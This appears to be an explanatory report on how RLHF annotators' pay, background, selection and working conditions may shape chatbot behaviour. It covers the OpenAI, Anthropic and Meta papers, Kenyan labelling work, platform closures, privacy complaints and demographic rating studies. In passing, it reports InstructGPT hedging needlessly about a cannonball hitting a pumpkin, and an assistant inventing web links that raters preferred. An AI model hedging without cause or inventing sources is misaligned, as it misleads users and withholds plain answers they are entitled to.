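# Who Labels the Preferences: Annotator Pay, Background and Expertise in RLHF, and Whether Early Labels Leave Lasting Traces in Models

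## How a labeller's judgement becomes part of a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads a prompt and two or more answers from a model, and records which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones people preferred. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and the developers of most leading chatbots have used some form of the method since. Developers call these people annotators, labellers or raters. Annotators work for pay, often through a contracting firm, and follow the developer's written instructions.

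Annotators' pay, time pressure, background and knowledge could plausibly affect the choices they make, and a chatbot trained on those choices could carry the effect too. This is hard to test because several steps lie between one person's choice and a model's behaviour, and an influence can fade or grow at each of them.

### What annotators do

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do to turn it into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush,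 gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Annotators can contribute to post-training in two ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI chose about forty contractors, partly for their agreement with its researchers, and they first wrote example answers. The training set for this stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), held some 13,000 prompts with their answers, which the model learned to imitate word by word.

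The contractors then judged answers that models had written. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, graded each from 1 to 7, marked yes or no for each of a list of faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the training data produced many more preference labels, each recording which of two answers the contractor preferred. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison. Contractors who judged the same material agreed about 73% of the time, so for many pairs the label depended on which contractor judged them.

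A preference label carries less information than a written example, and a different kind. Lambert points out that the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternatives. Lambert also describes SFT as mainly teaching the format of an answer, and preference training as mainly teaching style and other qualities that are hard to write down. Annotators' tastes can influence style the most, because often no fact determines which of two tones is right.

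The division of labour has changed since 2022. According to Lambert, strong models now write most SFT examples, while the leading developers still buy human preference labels and treat them as a competitive advantage. A human label costs a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for a label from a model (AI feedback). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer kind of post-training, uses automatic checks to score answers to mathematical and coding problems, so no annotator has to judge them.

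### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Training involves far more answers than anyone could label. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference labels to give any answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that annotators choose A about 73% of the time. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula does not include who made each choice or why. Zhao (2026) concludes in a university lecture, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, that if raters systematically favour longer or politer answers, the reward model will also score those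 answers higher.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a model that chases its scores without restraint can drift into text that no annotator would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. They measure drift as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and compare the model with a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about where such training ends if it runs to completion:

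policy(answer) ∝ reference policy(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

"Policy" here means the probability that the model gives that answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues then used this result to dispense with the reward model. Taking logarithms expresses the reward as β × log(policy / reference policy), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts B's reward from A's, so the Bradley-Terry formula can predict a label from the trained model's own probabilities. Developers can then train directly on the labels. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same optimum as RLHF but is simpler. Zhao warns that it also leaves no reward model to audit. DPO leaves no separate reward model, but the ratio of the two policies is itself a score. Anyone who has both the trained model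 and the reference model can compute it, though outsiders who study a closed commercial chatbot have neither.

### What the make-up of a pool can do

Together, the two formulas show how the composition of an annotator pool (all the annotators who work on a dataset) could affect a model. Suppose annotators compare answers that differ only in whether they open cheerfully. Group A supplies 70% of the annotators and prefers the cheerful answer 60% of the time. Group B supplies 30% and prefers it 40% of the time. The pooled preference is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the reward gap is ln(0.54 / 0.46) = 0.16. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a cheerful opening by exp(0.16 / 0.1), or about five. The last column of the table assumes a reference model that opens cheerfully half the time.

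| Group A : Group B | Pooled preference | Reward gap | Change in odds at β = 0.1 | Cheerful openings after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 : 30 | 54% | +0.16 | × 5 | 83% |
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 0 | none | 50% |
| 30 : 70 | 46% | −0.16 | × 0.2 | 17% |

Each labeller's taste is the same in every row, so recruitment alone moves the model from 17% to 83%. The amplification comes from β. At β = 1, the 70 : 30 pool would have produced a model that opens cheerfully 54% of the time, exactly matching the labels. In the middle row, the two camps cancel out, and the reward model learns the same thing as it would from people who had no preference.

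Collecting several labels per pair does not necessarily reduce the effect. If a developer gives each pair to three annotators drawn at random from the 70:30 pool and keeps only the majority label, the cheerful answer wins 56% of the time, and the odds rise elevenfold.

Real training does not meet the assumptions behind these figures. One is that the reward model isolates the feature. Answers differ in many ways at once, and if cheerful answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may score cheerfulness highly because annotators liked length, or miss cheerfulness altogether. Another is that training reaches the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02, which in theory would make the same 54% preference multiply the odds about three thousand times, but a run of finite length is unlikely to get there. The calculation gives the direction of an effect and shows that a small lean in the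 labels could become a large one in the model, but it does not predict how large.

It also assumes that 70% of the annotators produce 70% of the labels, which is true only if everyone labels at the same rate. Someone who works full time contributes more labels than someone who works only at weekends, so terms of employment can change the mix of judgements in the data even when the annotators stay the same.

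### The steps that evidence has to cover

An annotator's circumstances can affect a chatbot only through a chain of causes. Working conditions and background affect labels, labels shape the reward model (or, under DPO, the chatbot directly), the reward model shapes the released model, and the released model may shape later ones. Evidence for one link does not establish the next. Payroll records show who worked and for how much, but not whether better pay would have changed any labels. If older and younger raters disagree, their differences may cancel out when the labels are pooled. A chatbot may share a phrase with its annotators because the phrase was common in the base model's training text.

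The developer's instructions are another possible explanation for a model's habits. When InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have picked up the pattern. If so, other contractors given the same instructions would probably have produced the same hedging. A trace of the annotators is a measurable feature of a model's output that would differ if other annotators had labelled its data, so the hedging would not count as one. It would reflect the instructions from OpenAI's researchers.

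Ouyang and colleagues also measured how closely reward models fit the particular people who labelled their training data. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training. So most of what the reward models learned was common to the contractors. But OpenAI had screened these contractors in the same way, so the result cannot show what the models would have learned from a differently recruited pool.

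Outsiders cannot yet trace the whole path from labellers' judgements to a model's behaviour in any single case. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data and described how they collected it. The evidence therefore covers separate parts of that path, in different models and groups of workers.

A trace of labellers' judgement shows *persistence* if it survives further training of the same model, and *inheritance* if it passes into a new one. Persistence depends on whether later training overwrites the trace. Some overwriting is likely, since Lambert notes that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if further stages follow. A new base model does not start from the old one's parameters, so it must inherit a trace by another route, which may be old preference labels that developers reuse, text that the earlier model wrote,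 or AI feedback from it.

Old labels are probably the least influential of these routes at large developers, because those developers want comparisons between answers from their current family of models. Training on model-written text has become routine. The SFT data for Tülu 3, for example, came largely from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some developers have recently gone further and trained a final model to match the word-by-word probabilities of several specialist models. A habit can also pass to another developer's model without lasting in the original, since a company may train it out of its chatbot after someone else has used the chatbot's answers as training data.

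### Biased by what standard?

Measurement can show that annotators left a trace in a model, but calling that trace a bias requires a standard to compare it with, and the standard depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) describes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would if they had the time. On the *evidence* model, annotators inform the designers about something the designers do not get to decide, such as whether a statement is true or what a community believes and likes. On the *authority* model, annotators represent the population, and their choices bind the designers to some degree, even if the designers disagree.

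Each model of the labeller's role calls for a different pool. A developer who wants labellers to extend its own judgement should select people who agree with it, check their answers against its own and treat disagreement as noise. A developer who wants evidence about facts should look for expertise. For evidence about a community's preferences, it needs a pool that reflects the community, and it should preserve disagreement because it is trying to learn the spread of opinion. If the labellers' judgements are meant to carry authority, the developer must also select labellers randomly or representatively, and removing dissenters would take away the basis for that authority.

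An annotator might prefer an answer that quotes a song's swear words in full when the company's policy is to mask them. Under the extension model, the label is an error, and the company may simply overrule it. Under the evidence model, the label is a sound observation about what the community finds offensive even if most people would have chosen otherwise, because the size of the minority is part of what the evidence should show. Under the authority model, the label is a vote. But if an annotator prefers a confident answer that gets a drug dose wrong, Coyne would treat the question as one of fact, and the label would be wrong however representative the annotator was.

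Coyne places InstructGPT under the extension model, and its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But in the same discussion they also named the contractors' preferences, which they said were influenced by, among other things, the labelling being a paid job. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with RLHF work published the same year by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which fits the evidence model better. Annotators themselves may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a person could reasonably do so by applying company policy, private conviction or the standards of the neighbourhood. Coyne suggests that some disagreement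 between annotators may therefore come from different ideas of the job, which would partly explain the low agreement that many projects report.

What counts as an error in the worked example depends on the standard chosen. Suppose that the public divides evenly between groups A and B. If the designers want cheerful openings, the 46% of labels that went the other way are mistakes under the extension model. If the labels are treated as evidence about the public, the 70 : 30 pool overstates the taste for cheerfulness by four points. Under the authority model, group A has cast votes that belonged to group B. A representative sample would correct the labels in the last two cases, but the trained model could still misrepresent the public. Even if 54% of the public's own choices favoured a cheerful opening, training at β = 0.1 would produce a chatbot that opened cheerfully 83% of the time.

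## Employment records: who the annotators were, what they were paid and how the pool changed

Developers disclosed the most about their annotators in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each described in a paper how they had selected people to label data for an early assistant. Later information comes mainly from journalists, workers and legal complaints. The market has changed a good deal since then, and the best-documented annotators are no longer typical.

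### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI found its contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers. To screen candidates, Ouyang and colleagues had them flag sensitive passages and rank model answers, then compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing.

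OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and kept their judgements out of the training data. These workers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model it was built on, about as often as the screened contractors did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. The two groups may not have judged equally hard pairs, but the figures give no sign that screening increased agreement. They are weaker evidence about taste, because two groups can easily agree that an assistant is better than a text predictor and still disagree about how the assistant should sound.

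Nineteen of the roughly forty contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The reported nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, which is a second language for most people in most of those countries. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

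Ouyang and colleagues say their labellers came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, probably counting the Bangladeshis as Southeast Asian. The list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, and ten people chose "Southeast Asian", though only four were Filipino. With so few respondents, how the Bangladeshis are classified changes the description of the whole pool.

Of the same 19 people, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. Six found the task repetitive, and all 19 were glad to have done it. The questionnaire had no question about how much they were paid. Contractors who disliked the work may also have been less likely to answer a survey from the client.

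### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic selected its annotators by how they wrote. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the researchers first invited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small online tasks for a set fee. They admitted only workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried workers from other countries and without the qualification. Their impression from spot-checks was that this work was considerably worse, but they did not study it systematically.

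The researchers then found that about twenty people had produced some 80% of the data. They read these people's conversations with the model and kept on those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hired a similar number of people on Upwork, which brought the group of "select" workers to about thirty. A larger group of MTurk workers did occasional tasks, mostly trying to provoke the model into harmful answers.

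Bai and colleagues tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, which for larger employers was $14 an hour in 2021 and $15 in 2022. They raised the fee when a slower model made tasks take longer, and often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems. MTurk paid by the task, while Upwork workers could be paid by the hour. The select group had about as many MTurk workers as Upwork workers, but in a typical week the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons, or four to six times as many per person on average. Bai and colleagues attributed this to MTurk workers taking on more work and to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations.

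The terms of employment affected how much each group of annotators contributed to the dataset. A reward model trained on these labels learned mostly from about fifteen people on piece rates, although they were about half of the annotators. Bai and colleagues do not compare the two groups' choices, so the effect on the model is unknown.

The select workers gave most of the labels, and half of them came from the same crowd as the other workers. Both groups received a demographic survey, which 28 select workers and 115 others answered. Among those who answered, 68% of the select workers and 82% of the others were white, and about 71% of the select workers had at least a college degree, compared with 64% of the others. The select workers were also younger, with none over 54, compared with about one in six of the others.

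Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and workers each independently found it 75% of the time, they would agree on about 63% of pairs. Real differences in taste or difficult comparisons could produce the same figure.

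There is some evidence that hard choices lower agreement scores. When the researchers had workers review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to score lower, because the model's two answers were harder to tell apart. A developer that dismissed people for low agreement might have lost the annotators who raised the most difficult topics.

Bai and colleagues also report that workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The expanded instructions warned that the model had no internet access and invented websites, and told workers to treat any link with great suspicion. Checking links takes time, so workers paid by the task have a reason to skip it. But salaried workers also skip checks, and the paper does not report how often workers on each platform preferred answers with broken links.

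### Meta's tests

Meta tested candidates at greater length, using four tests described in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its second generation of open models. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% for the opening part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. The third had 31 questions that asked candidates to grade and rank answers, and they passed if they matched the earlier responses of Meta's team on more than 26. For the last test, candidates wrote at least six answers, which Meta marked by hand.

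Meta's third test required at least 87% agreement, well above OpenAI's soft cut-off of 75%, though Meta's questions may have been easier. Both companies chose annotators partly because their judgments matched those of staff. Meta's appendix on annotation does not include the annotators' number, nationalities or pay.

After annotators wrote example answers for Meta, the answers went to a team of content managers, who could correct mistakes and improve "structure, cohesiveness and style" before approving them. Some of the wording could therefore be a reviewer's, which makes it harder to explain a chatbot's prose by the nationality of the annotators who drafted its training data.

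| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic | Meta (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 | About 30 select workers and a larger occasional group | Not given |
| Source | Upwork, Scale AI | MTurk, Upwork | Not given |
| Main basis of selection | Agreement with researchers, writing, sensitivity | Quality of conversation | Agreement with staff, writing |
| Location or nationality | At least ten nationalities among 18 answers | MTurk workers all US-based | Not given |
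| Pay | 17 of 19 called it fair | Target well above California's minimum wage | Not given |

OpenAI and Meta also gave their annotators different instructions. While collecting training labels, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Meta told the people who wrote its examples to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. If Llama 2 turned out more cautious than InstructGPT, these instructions could explain the difference, so it would be weak evidence about the character of Llama 2's annotators.

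### Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

The best-known report on annotator pay concerns the labelling of toxic content rather than preferences. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such text from training data.

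These workers labelled passages by the kind of harmful content they contained, rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, and their labels were used to train a detector. Mistakes could make a filter too strict or too lax, and so affect what ChatGPT withheld or what was left out of its training data. Such labels influence tone and vocabulary much less directly than preference labels do. The InstructGPT survey also does not suggest that its contractors were mainly African, since the only African nationality among the 18 answers was Zimbabwean. However, more than half of the contractors did not answer, and some of those may have been Kenyan.

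Perrigo saw payslips and other internal documents and interviewed four employees. Take-home pay was about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

The workload is also in dispute, and it affects label quality more directly. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while the company said 70. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight minutes at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker on the highest quota could not have finished reading many of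 the long passages. Workers' pay also depended partly on meeting speed and accuracy targets.

In March 2022 a worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify an ambiguous description of sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

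Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It blamed a separate request from OpenAI for images, some in illegal categories. Employees said managers had also mentioned bad publicity over Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

Perrigo's four interviewees and OpenAI's 19 survey respondents give almost opposite accounts of working for the same company. The two groups did different jobs for different intermediaries. The survey respondents were contractors who volunteered answers to their client, while the interviewees were Kenyan employees who spoke anonymously to a reporter investigating their employer. Neither group's answers can be used to estimate how annotators in general felt about their work.

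### Scale AI leaves three countries

Kenyans also did other AI work through Remotasks, a platform run by a subsidiary of Scale AI. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting, media labelling and AI model training among its tasks, and describes the platform as popular with young unemployed Kenyans and people supplementing low wages. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes the email that workers received: "We are discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024." The company promised to pay for completed work but gave no specific reason for the closure. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month, according to the technology journalist Jon Gold, who cited the news site Rest of World.

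Mophat Okinyi, who had worked in Nairobi for both Sama and Remotasks, interviewed others affected by Remotasks’ closure. In *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) says the company shut down thousands of accounts in African countries, and treats this as discrimination by location. Okinyi's career shows that some people moved between moderation, filtering and training work, so their English and judgement could have entered AI products by several routes, even if the best-known Kenyan project was only for a filter.

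A withdrawal like this could help researchers look for traces of early labels, because a large supplier dropped workers in three countries at a known date, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with chatbots' prose style. If those workers had supplied a large share of a developer's labels, the mix of tastes in its data would have changed abruptly. A comparison of Meta's Llama models has used the withdrawal to look for such traces. But Remotasks also sold other kinds of work, such as labelling laser scans for cars, and the news reports do not give the share of its African or Pakistani workers who judged chatbot answers, or identify the developers they did this for.

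### From rankings to grading criteria

Since then, developers have increasingly hired credentialed professionals through companies such as Mercor and Surge AI. By late 2026, advertised rates for lawyers had reached $400 an hour, about 300 times the lowest take-home pay at Sama, although this compares an advertised maximum for one profession with actual after-tax wages for a different job. Advertisements also leave out how many people get the top rate, how many hours of work they get and how long they spend qualifying without pay.

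Nearly nine in ten of OpenAI's respondents in 2022 already had a degree, and seven of the 19 had a master's. The change is that developers now pay for knowledge of a particular field. A general annotator can say which of two explanations of a contract reads better, but a lawyer may notice that the better-written one is wrong. The price of experts' labels doesn't show whether they are better.

The work has changed too. Professionals increasingly write rubrics, which are grading criteria that a model or an automatic system uses to score answers. For example, a lawyer might write a rubric for a question about leaving a lease early. An answer earns three points for finding the break clause and two for giving the right notice period, and loses five for citing a case that does not exist. An answer that gets the first two right scores 5, or 0 if it also invents a case.

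The lawyer's list of criteria applies to every answer the model tries for that prompt in training, possibly hundreds, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. If the list takes half an hour to write at $400 an hour, it costs $200, as much as 200 preference labels at a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate. A mistake in the list can also affect all of those answers. For example, if the lawyer forgets that notice periods differ between jurisdictions, training will reward every answer that omits this.

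On the other hand, criteria leave less room for unspoken taste. A labeller who likes cheerful openings can reward them without noticing, but a lawyer writing criteria has to list them, and a colleague can then object. Vague criteria are an exception, because the grading model has to interpret a phrase like "clear explanation", and its own training then influences the score.

### Models join the pool

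Some language models now label preferences in place of human annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, describes asking language models to choose between two answers. The researchers gave the models the guideline they had written for human annotators, after cutting the sentences about using language models and, for models that could not browse, those about searching the web. Each request included up to eight labeled pairs as examples, followed by the pair to judge.

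The judges were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, and open models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. They were in effect a pool of annotators. The researchers gave them instructions and examples, and later replaced the weaker chat models with newer and larger ones. Any bias the judges shared would end up in the labels, including any that came from earlier annotators.

The boundary between human and machine labels is also blurred. The guideline for human annotators contained sentences about language models, so the researchers evidently expected such tools to come up in human annotation. A dataset described as human-labelled may therefore include judgements that people made with a model's help, and their share is hard to establish afterwards.

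Human annotation has continued alongside labeling by models, even though models' labels cost less than a hundredth as much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new preference labels in each round of training, while also using text generated by its latest models. Some of the data ranked an edited answer above both the chosen and the rejected one. When a person did the editing, their own wording became the preferred answer, so their English entered the data more directly than it would have through a choice between two model answers.

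During those rounds, Meta also trained each new reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the newest batches for DPO. An annotator who left after the first round could therefore still affect the final round's reward model.

### Hours, pay and monitoring on Outlier

Scale AI's work with language models now runs largely through another platform, Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters, says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and names Meta, OpenAI and Google among its clients. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI. The freelancer count is not comparable with OpenAI's forty contractors, who worked on one project, because it covers many kinds of task and includes people without regular work. The client list is more informative, because rival developers that buy labels from the same platform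 could end up with chatbots that share habits without copying one another.

Evidence about working conditions there is thin and comes mostly from people with a complaint. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a man in Brighton who was looking for extra income and answered an online advertisement in December 2024, shortly before starting a PhD in literature. He says he was paid nothing for his work. The company did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about his case. One account cannot show how common unpaid work is, but it does show that recruiting better-educated people does not guarantee them better treatment.

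On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, and that Outlier records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm, and the complaints say that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. Noyb wants regulators to fine Scale AI and to examine how the platform assigns tasks.

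Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. The company says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. The complaints also accuse the company of not answering workers' requests for their own data. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

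Close monitoring could make labels better or worse. A worker who knows that the platform records every pause might read more carefully, or might hurry to avoid looking idle. The complaints concern whether the monitoring is lawful, not how it affects labels, but they show that Scale AI may hold a detailed log of how long each person spent on each judgement, which researchers lack.

### Who was at the keyboard

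Even a platform's own records may identify the wrong person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, where sellers offer ready-made profiles and proxies that disguise a user's location. One advertisement showed the dashboard of an Outlier account. Someone on another continent may therefore be using an account registered in Vienna. Platforms have an obvious reason to keep checking identities, although this does not settle whether the checks that noyb describes are proportionate.

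The trade also makes a platform's official withdrawal from a country weaker evidence that workers there stopped. Some people whom Remotasks shut out in March 2024 may have kept working under borrowed names, on that platform or another. The closure date therefore may not be when Kenyan English stopped entering the data, and counts of accounts by country may misstate where the workers were.

Even perfect records would not show what the same people would have chosen on other terms, or what other people would have chosen in their place. Anthropic unintentionally came close to running an experiment on pay. It had about fifteen select workers from MTurk, which paid by the task, and about as many from Upwork, which suited hourly pay, all talking to the same models for the same researchers. Any difference in their labels might be due to pay, but it might also arise because people who look for hourly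 contracts may differ from those who take small tasks. The two groups also judged different answers, since each worker chose what to discuss.

Separating these causes requires different people to judge the same answers, and similar people to judge them under different conditions.

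## Rating studies: how far background predicts a person's labels

Researchers who ask people of known background to judge the same or similar items find average differences between groups on some questions. They also find that a person's age, race or education poorly predicts that person's choices.

### Offensive comments, polite emails and reading questions

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and paid them $12 an hour. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments are, rating how polite office emails are, rewriting emails more politely, and answering questions by highlighting words in a passage. For three of the tasks, Pei and Jurgens estimated how much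 each trait shifted the scores, holding the item and the other traits constant.

| | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 262 | 506 | 459 |
| Items | 1,500 | 3,718 | 1,000 |
| Judgements | 13,036 | 25,042 | 4,576 |
| Black compared with White annotators | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
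| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Significant differences (5% level), out of 16 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

The gaps between groups are mostly a small fraction of a point. Men and women gave almost identical offensiveness ratings, although some earlier studies had found a difference.

Pei and Jurgens found 34 significant results in 48 tests, where chance alone would produce two or three. However, their model allowed for differences between items but not between annotators. It therefore treated each person's 50 offensiveness or politeness ratings as independent evidence, although someone who is easily offended will tend to rate all 50 comments high. If such habits account for a tenth of the remaining variation, the standard errors should be √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4, times as large. On that assumption, 10 of the 14 politeness differences would still be significant,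 including those for education and for most age groups, but only 2 of the 11 offensiveness differences would.

These results are also hard to apply to chatbots because a habit of scoring everything higher doesn't change which of two answers a person prefers. If Black annotators rated every comment 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, both groups would still agree about which of two comments was worse, so a reward model fitted to their comparisons would learn the same thing from either group.

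Correlations avoid this problem, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' scores from an earlier project, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly White. But the number of ratings may explain much of the gap. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment might get six ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of six. Individuals agreed so weakly in this task that the extra noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

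### Ratings of chatbot answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate live chatbot answers. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset has 68,371 ratings.

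The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of the regional shifts are probably noise, because these two were the largest among many combinations of model and group, and the ranking also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so most did not judge the same answers. Of the coefficients linking personal traits to the topics people raised, 11% were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times what chance would produce. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. A model might therefore do badly with one group because of what that group asked. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Their ratings still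 differed from person to person, but fourteen people are too few to show how much religion affected the ratings.

A much larger study has the same weakness. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then picked a winner overall and on four narrower qualities. The study covered 28 models and collected 119,890 judgements. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

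Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. The statistical model did limit false positives by pulling each group's estimates towards the overall average unless the data were strong. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically balanced samples and so has an interest in showing that such samples matter.

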